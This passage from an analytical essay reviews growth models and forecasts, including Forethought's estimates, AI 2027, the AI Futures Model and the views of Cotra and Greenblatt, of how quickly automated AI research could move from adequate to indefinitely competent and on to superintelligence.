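The equation also leaves out the possibility of getting permanently stuck. As long as *r* is above zero, more research always produces more progress. At an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop. A fizzle is therefore compatible with indefinite competence, which has no minimum speed. The model assumes that nothing can stop AIs permanently and describes how quickly they improve, so it can't show how they reach that condition. It helps to estimate the interval only if the AIs gain the missing skills as a by-product of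 general improvement or through the kind of self-training that Nesov described, because faster research should then bring those skills sooner.

The starting points don't match either, because AIs that could replace any remote researcher would be well past adequacy. At adequacy, unaided AIs might take years to achieve a single doubling. But companies would presumably keep their researchers at that stage, so the early part of the interval would run at the combined speed of people and AIs, which should be at least as fast as people alone. For that part, the pace of AI research at the time is a better guide than the pace of barely capable agents working alone.

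### Where Forethought's numbers come from

Researchers estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an *r* of about 4, but they advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

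They put more weight on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared the number of people publishing in the field with the fall in computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data used in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Epoch's preliminary internal work suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

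Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, might multiply *r* by up to two. Entirely new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. These adjustments give a range of roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing quickly during past software progress, but stops growing in their scenario.

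The adjustments are as large as the measurement they start from, and they rest mainly on judgement. The final range also includes 1, the value that separates accelerating progress from slowing progress. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 3.3 months at the top of the range and 85 years at the bottom. Though reluctant to give a figure, Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown.

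For the starting speed, they estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. This is a compromise between doubling times of about eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four months for the efficiency of running them. The computing power used to train one leading system can later run a huge number of copies, so they expect automated researchers to do as much work as millions of excellent human ones. They guess that this would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Their examples use one month to allow for new capabilities as well as efficiency, but they say this figure is largely illustrative.

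Eth and Davidson also describe a slower start, closer to the point where AIs can barely do the research. The first AIs to automate it might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, so ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect that stage to last between several months and a small number of years, because better software would keep reducing the computing power each AI needs to do its work. A thousandfold reduction is about ten halvings, which would take five years at six months each or ten months at one month each. This is one of the few published estimates that begin with barely adequate automated research. However, it ends when AIs are plentiful and need little computing power, and they could still get stuck after that.

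Software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever, so *r* must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson estimate the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI with people. A brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up and finish training, for a total of about 10^24 operations. Training the largest AI systems at the time had taken close to 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would have allowed a hundredfold improvement, or nearly seven doublings. They expect the first fully automated researchers to take far more computing to train than those systems did, which would leave room for more doublings. They also see no reason to think the human brain is the limit.

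In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put such guesses into a simulation and ran it many times with different values. To estimate the ceiling, they interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the brain, then had others review the results. One of the two researchers later agreed in a comment that it was fair to criticize their range as much too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The ceiling affects the size of an explosion more than the interval. Human brains can already do AI research, so a ceiling would keep AIs from indefinite competence only if software on the available chips could never match what people do collectively.

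### Whether chips would hold the research back

A thousand times as many automated researchers might have a thousand times as many ideas, but they would have the same chips on which to test them. If experiments limit progress, most of the extra thinking is useless. This is the main objection to the short estimates, and Eth and Davidson take it seriously. They had four replies:

- Better software makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
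- Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- Abundant labour makes each experiment more useful. AIs could check every design for bugs, choose the most informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result was clear.
- Research could move towards methods that need less computing, such as prompting, fine-tuning and better tools, or even towards systems that someone designs explicitly instead of training.

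The first reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Better software would then reduce the computing each experiment needs, but it would also lead companies to build more capable models, which need larger experiments. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this possibility. The replies about small experiments and better designs are stronger, but for progress to keep accelerating, the AIs would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from a fixed amount of computing.

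Economists describe the disagreement using the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power, written σ. It measures how easily a company can replace one with the other and still get the same amount of research done. If wages double relative to the price of computing and σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much computing per worker. If σ is zero, it will keep the ratio the same, because extra computing is no use without extra workers.

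In automated research the substitution would go the other way, with plentiful AI labour replacing scarce computing. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important and the amount of AI labour then rises a hundredfold, while computing stays fixed. The standard formula gives these results:

| σ | Effective research effort after a hundredfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as much |
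| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | no change |

When σ is below 1, effective effort has an upper limit, no matter how many AIs are added. In this example, with σ at 0.5, the limit is twice the starting level, and multiplying the labour by 100 brings effort very close to it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires every discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible.

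An upper limit on research effort slows progress without stopping it. Suppose effort has already reached the limit when the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, because improving the AIs no longer increases research effort. With an *r* of 2, ten doublings take more than six years, compared with 3.3 months without the limit. Three doublings take 4.4 months, compared with 2.2. Limited compute therefore rules out a short interval if many doublings are needed, but not if only a few are.

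Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they tested how strongly computing per employee responded. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes.

They then tried a second model in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, which makes sense if they couldn't do without large experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically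 indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs the model is meant to compare. Once the calculation also controls for training computing, only the number of employees can vary. The headcounts included sales and operations staff, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

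The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of the leading models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were what mattered. Whitfill and Wu therefore ask readers to treat both results with caution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

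Cunningham and colleagues describe another way computing could hold the research back. Hans Gundlach and others found that many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, once the best algorithms needed more computing than was available for training, better ones would not raise capability until more chips arrived. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more computing every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

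Hardware won't stay fixed, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Treating it as constant is reasonable over three or four months but much too pessimistic over several years. A chip shortage can therefore lengthen a short interval, but the shortage eases as the interval goes on.

### The time it takes to retrain

Better software does not improve the AI researchers until someone has trained a new system with it. Eth and Davidson suggest that AIs could use some of their efficiency gains to make training runs shorter than today's. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable system.

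If each run takes *k* times as long as the one before, and *k* is below 1, the total time can't exceed the length of the first run divided by (1 − *k*), however many runs there are. With a first run of two months, the limit is eight months when *k* is 0.75 and 20 months when *k* is 0.9. Five runs would take about six months when *k* is 0.75 and about eight when it is 0.9, compared with ten months if the runs didn't get shorter.

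Shortening the runs uses up progress that could otherwise make the next system more capable. In the example of the thirtyfold gain, this takes about a third of the progress. If *r* is only slightly above 1, the rest may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson estimated separately that the need to retrain would multiply the time from the first fully automated researchers to strongly superhuman AI by between one and three. Applying the same factor to the 6.3 months for ten doublings at an *r* of 1.2 gives a range of 6.3 to 19 months.

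Eth and Davidson also suggest avoiding long training runs by improving prompts and tools, fine-tuning briefly, or modifying parts of an existing system. These methods would improve efficiency. But if Nesov is right to doubt that such quick adaptations can teach a model a deep new skill, an AI that lacks such a skill has to wait for a substantial training run, however fast the rest of the research is going.

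### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already contributes enough to its own progress for that progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Fully automating the research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the AIs improved.

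Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to be greater than 1:

- *The return to research.* This is equivalent to *r*, except that they count computing as part of research effort. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1.
- *The response of capability to better algorithms.* They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
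- *The response of research effort to capability.* They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

The condition requires about 15% more research effort for every additional point on the index. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

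Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points gained since February 2025, when estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by roughly 50%, but effort would have to rise by 100% to keep up with the growing difficulty of the research. If nothing else grew, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, much like the row for an *r* of 0.7 in the earlier table.

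The shortfall is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve and use a threefold gain per year, from a 2024 study of training efficiency. A newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers all the stages of building a model, is tenfold. Using that figure in their condition, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the present 9%. Other corrections would widen the shortfall. Research effort may have been growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Coding is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers is a smaller gain for research as a whole.

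The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little measurable use to a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising. It also describes AIs that work alongside people. Their contribution is now limited partly because people still have to do the remaining tasks, and that limit would largely disappear by the time AIs could do the research alone. The feedback could therefore be strong enough when the interval begins, even if it is too weak today.

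Acceleration might also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AIs are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing it needs to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further gains have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. They expect that AIs will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. An observer who measured only the first few months of automated research could easily mistake a growth spurt for lasting acceleration.

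Most of these models treat better AI as more of the same labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of technological advances, which increase the amount of research AIs can do per unit of computing and shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. In this model, tasks are complements, so plentiful work on some can't make up for a lack of work on others. If people left while any tasks still required them, research would stop, just as farming would in Cotra's example.

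The second effect could help supply the missing number of doublings. The model's parameter μ sets how strongly an advance shrinks the human-only share. If μ is 1, each doubling of technology halves the share, and getting from one task in ten to one in a thousand takes about seven doublings. If μ is 0.5, it takes about thirteen. These values are illustrative, and the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments. But AIs that need a person for one task in a thousand could make real progress before they got stuck on one, which is close to what adequacy without indefinite competence would look like in practice. Measuring μ in real AI research would therefore help more in estimating the length of the interval than a more precise value of *r*.

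## Forecasts that add up the gaps between milestones

Growth models don't specify how much automated AI research must improve to go from adequate to indefinitely competent. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, guess the size of that gap. They choose a series of milestones, estimate how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI, and then work out how much AI would shorten that time.

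The group first used this method for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained why they expected the gap between those two milestones to be so short. But the scenario's pace did not come from the calculation. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained that changing the pace would have meant rewriting much of the scenario. The forecast helped them space out the milestones, but they used it mostly to explain what they already believed.

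### Dividing human years by the speed-up

Suppose, as an invented example, that people working without AI would need 15 years to cross some gap. If AI made research a constant 25 times faster, the work would take 15 ÷ 25 years, or about seven months. But AIs get better as the work goes on, so the speed-up rises. If it rises from 25 to 250, growing by the same percentage with each human-year of work, the first human-year of work takes about two weeks and the last about a day and a half. The whole gap takes 2.8 months.

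For a gap of *Y* human-only years and a speed-up that rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the time in years is:

(*Y* ÷ *s*₀) × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁) ÷ ln(*s*₁/*s*₀)

If the speed-up rises from 5 to 50 instead, the same 15 years of human-only work take about 14 months. The answer therefore depends on how long the work would take without AI and how much AI would speed it up, and nobody has measured either. No company has spent years trying to make this kind of progress without AI, and the systems that would provide the speed-up don't exist yet.

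The human-only rate, *H*, cancels out of this division, leaving the time people and AIs would take together. That time doesn't show whether the AIs would get stuck without people.

### The three gaps in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland used four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.
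- A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further above the company's best researcher than the best is above the median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- *Superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

They assumed that the computing power available for training stopped growing at the first milestone. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

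| Gap | Human-only time | Speed-up | Median time with AI help | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | none to 0.95 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | two weeks to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | four days to over a century |

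The median times for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median total is about a year, because a long delay in any one gap lengthens the total.

Only the first gap resembles the interval from adequacy to indefinite competence. It starts when people still choose most of the experiments and ends when AIs match the best human researchers at everything AI research involves, so they could presumably get past any obstacle those researchers could. On this reading, AI 2027's estimate of the interval is closer to four months than to a year, plus however long AIs had been adequate before they became superhuman coders. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for that first gap, with a range from zero to 2.1 years.

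Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated four human-only years by asking what a superhuman coder might still lack. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the formula to their guesses.

| What is missing | Chance | Human-only time | With a speed-up rising from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | none | none |
| Skills that new training tasks could teach without using more computing | 25% | 2 years | 2 months |
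| Skills that need much more computing to train | 30% | about 5 years | 6 months |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data | 30% | about 5 years | 6 months |

The second row is close to Nesov's argument, in which the system only needs someone or something to build the right training tasks. The last row is the most doubtful. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their estimate of five years by citing game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero. But dividing by five is right only if fast coding helps as much with a missing scientific idea as with everything else. If Nesov is right that AIs might need about as many years as people to make certain breakthroughs, work that would take humans alone five years would still take close to five years.

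The estimate also depends on the starting date. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and argue that most barriers that could delay a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have delayed the coder too. That argument is weaker if the coder arrives in 2035, after several hard problems have turned up.

### How they chose the later numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years for the second gap from the length of the first. They assume that the field has accumulated 10 years' worth of research when AIs match the company's median researcher, and that it needs another 5 to match the best, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The second gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to nearly 34, which takes 19 more. If the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years for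 the second. With AI help, the second gap would then take about 11 months instead of under four.

The speed-ups are no firmer. To get the first one, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which abundant coding would help a company use scarce computing power:

- Giving all the computing to the most promising project for a while might speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times.
- Running smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2.
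- Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early might add another 1.2 to 2.
- More elaborate experiments might add 1.1 to 1.5.
- Blind spots shared by identical copies might take away up to a fifth.

Together these gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same technique gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. That number felt too high to them, so they used surveys instead.

In one of the surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress and not just software, then multiplied it by 2.5 because the AIs in their forecast would all be as good as the best researcher. The result was 24. A second calculation, based on other small surveys and guesses, gave 26.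 Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

That factor and the next speed-up both come from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers, or 3.25 times counting only their research judgement. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that better judgement keeps speeding up progress at the same rate beyond the human range.

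The simulation drew different human-only times on each run but kept the speed-ups fixed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. The second calculation gave a 90% range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's speed-up. If the speed-up then rises tenfold, the 19-year gap takes 11 months with a starting value of 8 and under three weeks with a starting value of 139.

FutureSearch's forecasters thought people alone would cross this second gap in 11.5 years, less time than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, but that it would take a year with AI help. Speed-ups of 25- to 250-fold would have reduced 11.5 years to about two months. Three forecasters' medians needn't fit together exactly, but these imply that they expected AIs to help much less than that.

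### A critic and an error

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the best-known criticism of the AI 2027 forecasts. It examined the companion forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, so most of it concerns when the interval begins, but two complaints also apply to the interval's length. titotal showed that very different curves fitted the record of AI progress about equally well, so the forecasters' assumptions determined the outcome. Also, every simulation began from the same estimate of current ability, as if that estimate were certain.

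The first complaint applies more strongly to the takeoff forecast, because there is no record of automated research to fit a curve to. The forecast's fixed speed-ups have the same fault as the fixed starting point. Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were good and led to changes in the model, but that the criticism was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuition, which they consider unavoidable because the evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively.

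Lifland also described an error in the companion forecast, which treated a constant speed-up of two as permanently doubling the rate of software progress. A speed-up compares AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones facing the same problems at the same moment, and both slow down as the easy improvements run out. The takeoff forecast divides human-only times by a speed-up, which avoids the error only if those times already allow for the growing difficulty. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that allowance by intuition. Lifland considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them.

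### A model built around research taste

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates AI research continuously and calculates the time between milestones, so it no longer relies on a guess about how many years humans alone would take. Its first stage ends with the automated coder, its second with a superhuman AI researcher, and its third with superintelligence or, beyond that, the limits of intelligence. A superhuman AI researcher now only has to match the company's best people, and no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. This change makes the milestone a better stand-in for the end of the interval.

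The model separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. More coding labour speeds up research only until the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Improvements in taste run into that limit much later, because a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment.

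Better taste can also feed on itself. It makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient software, which improves the AIs' taste. Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers:

- β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Making software ten times as efficient requires 10^β times as much accumulated research.
- *m* sets how much the AIs' taste benefits. Software that is ten times as efficient raises the output of research by a factor of 10^*m*.

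Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β. With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so a tenfold gain in efficiency requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but raises research output only about 1.8 times. Each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30% less time. The values are very uncertain. The time per doubling falls in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it falls at least as steeply as in AI 2027.

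Whether each doubling of the speed-up takes less or more time than the last matters much less for the interval than for the time to superintelligence. In AI 2027, the speed-up rises from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman AI researcher, which is 2.3 doublings. Reaching superintelligence, at 2,000, takes 8.6 doublings from the same starting point. If the first doubling takes a month, the interval is 1.9 months when each doubling takes 30% less time than the last and 2.6 months when each takes 20% more, while the time to superintelligence increases from about three months to about 20. Someone who rejects a runaway acceleration could therefore still accept a short interval, provided the speed-ups are about right and the first doubling is quick.

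The weakest input is how fast AIs' research taste improves. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AIs had passed through the range of human ability in other fields, then combined this with surveys about how much researchers' taste varies. Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly studied how research taste itself improves.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

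The AI Futures Project published both the model's results with Lifland's inputs and his own estimates after adjusting for what it leaves out:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He expected faster progress than the model mainly because AIs might also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy. Companies with abundant AI labour might also move towards research that needs less computing. Unlike the 2025 forecast, the model allows the supply of chips to grow, so decades of delay are less common when software progress fails to accelerate. It still gives a 38% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median of about a year.

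On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or a little more. He also gave a median of 1.25 years, or 15 months, for reaching AI that can match the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The second figure is more useful for the interval because such an AI could do AI research as well as the best researchers, and probably could have done so for some time before it matched the experts in every other field. If adequacy comes no earlier than the automated coder, his median for the interval would probably be shorter than 15 months.

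His median dates for the automated coder and for expert-level AI were about three years apart, even though his median for the gap between them was only 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that the first milestone arrives in 2, 5 or 15 years and the second follows half a year, one year or six years later, with equal chances in each case. Combining these gives nine possible dates for the second milestone, with a median of 8 years from now. The median dates are then three years apart, although the median gap is one year. Subtracting one published median date from another therefore tends to overestimate the typical gap when a few outcomes are very slow.

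Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input, and he didn't expect much such evidence within a year. He also doubted the model's pattern that an earlier start tends to mean a faster takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more steeply than AI 2027 did, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo suspected a late start might instead lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then.

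### What changed in 2026

The forecasters soon moved the start of takeoff earlier but hardly changed its length. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones stayed about the same. The only change to the takeoff forecast was a small adjustment to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made takeoff slightly faster.

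The August update from the AI Futures Project changed the model more, adding the retraining delay that Davidson had allowed for in his growth model. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The effect should be largest for forecasts of a few months, because one training run can take up much of that time.

New evidence about research taste pointed the other way. Preliminary results from a test that P-Zero Research was preparing suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AIs' taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. If the result extends to choosing research directions whose value takes years to appear, AIs might have most of the taste they need by the time they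 can automate coding, and the second stage could be very short. But it may not extend that far, because AIs should be expected to do best on tasks with checkable answers.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, made two rough corrections to the model's estimates of the time from automated coder to expert-level AI. He set a maximum for that time in each simulation, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for faster chip production. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for sequential steps that the model might omit. This minimum rules out a gap of only a few months in those simulations, but he chose both the six months and the 25% by judgement.

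The update also made explicit that the forecasts assume AI research progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed that research, the real gap would be longer, but this would not prove the forecasts wrong.

### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. In about 15 hours, Thomas Kwa built a version with eight inputs, which he described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He objected that the larger model was far too sensitive to one input, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the one before. Changing that input could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the input's value.

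This is mainly a criticism of the starting date, since time horizons don't directly affect the larger model's results after the automated coder arrives. The AI Futures Project accepted much of it in August and added two other ways of estimating the date, from how much AI speeds up coding and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, but none of them tests the assumptions about taste that determine how long takeoff lasts.

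In Kwa's model, the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves and computing power grows. People do the remaining tasks, and their labour limits overall progress. Automating 90% of the tasks therefore multiplies the effective supply of labour by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032, and most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa says his inputs are educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

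Kwa's model covers only the approach to automated research. It leaves out superhuman research taste, and Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if such taste makes research much more efficient. He also assumed, to be cautious, that *f* never reaches 100% and that AIs can't make up for tasks that only people can do. Research in the model would therefore stop as soon as the people left, so the AIs never become adequate by Cotra's test, even as research output grows a thousandfold.

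Kwa's inputs still suggest how long the last human tasks might take to disappear. Near the top of the S-curve, cutting the human share tenfold, for instance from 1% to 0.1%, takes 5 to 14 doublings of *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). He assumes that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. At that pace, each tenfold cut would take between 16 months and nearly four years. Automation would shorten this, but slower growth in computing power after 2029 would lengthen it.

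His model also implies much smaller speed-ups than AI 2027 did. Labour contributes only 12% to 35% of the combined effect of labour and computing, so a hundredfold increase in labour, with computing unchanged, multiplies research output by about 1.6 to 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a 25-fold speed-up by the time AIs could do all the research, partly because they counted on better research taste. If the speed-up stayed between 1.6 and 5, their first gap, which would take four years if only humans did the research, would take between ten months and two and a half years.

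## What forecasters and AI researchers estimate when asked

Forecasting models calculate a duration from guesses about speed-ups, research taste and years of human work. Some forecasters instead state how long they expect a stretch of progress to take. Their estimates are easy to understand but hard to check, because they often give only a sentence or two of reasoning. Ajeya Cotra is unusual in starting her estimate at adequacy.

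### Cotra's three years

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI research to reach her milestone of adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year after that. If indefinite competence arrives at about the same time as supremacy, her estimates imply that getting there from adequacy would take about three years, and only the part after parity could take months.

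There is some reason to place the far end there. Cotra expects the AIs this process produces to learn new skills with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, and such AIs could probably train themselves to get past most problems that would otherwise leave them permanently stuck. But they might stop getting permanently stuck well before then. If that happened at parity, the interval would be two years by her figures.

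Most of the three years come before parity, and Cotra expects the major acceleration only after it. Someone who accepts her milestones but expects the whole interval to last months has to explain why the first two years would shrink. Agents might become adequate only shortly before parity, for instance if they lacked a single skill needed for both. Or AI help might speed up research so much before parity that two years of progress took only a few months.

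On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Cotra said that once AI had fully or almost fully automated research at the leading company, progress that would otherwise take 10, 20 or 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months. These figures imply speed-ups from 5 times (ten years in two) to 60 times (thirty years in six months). She thought the default might be about 12 months to an uncontrollable superintelligence, though she also mentioned periods of two years and six years. These periods begin after parity, so they leave out the slow early part of the interval.

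She also considered a less even path, in which AIs that were good at AI research but useless at everything else could work for six months or a year and then find, by something like blind search, a design that improved extremely quickly. The interval would then end abruptly, with little warning in the months before.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts by then. If AI can't outperform those experts without first automating AI research, her odds imply that, if automation came in 2026, there would be a 50% chance of AI outperforming the experts within months, before the year ended. Progress would have to be unusually fast for automation to come that soon, so this is a poor guide to the typical gap.

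### Greenblatt's gap after parity

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave his own dates in the organization's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He used Cotra's idea of parity, which compares what a company would lose by firing its people with what it would lose by going back to the AI of 2020. He also quoted her medians for comparison.

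| Milestone | Greenblatt's median | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | early 2031 | early 2030 |
| AI that beats top experts at all remote work | about mid-2034 | |
| Parity in the industries that AI depends on | late 2034 | mid-2032 |

Greenblatt's last row also includes winning wars, which Cotra's doesn't. The date for AI that beats experts is his median date for parity plus the gap he gives of around 3.5 years.

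Greenblatt nevertheless estimated the median time between those two milestones at only about 1.75 years. This is shorter than the gap between his median dates partly because subtracting median dates overstates the typical gap when long delays are possible, as it did with Lifland's forecasts. The estimate also applies only if parity arrives before 2035, and he expects a faster takeoff when parity comes early.

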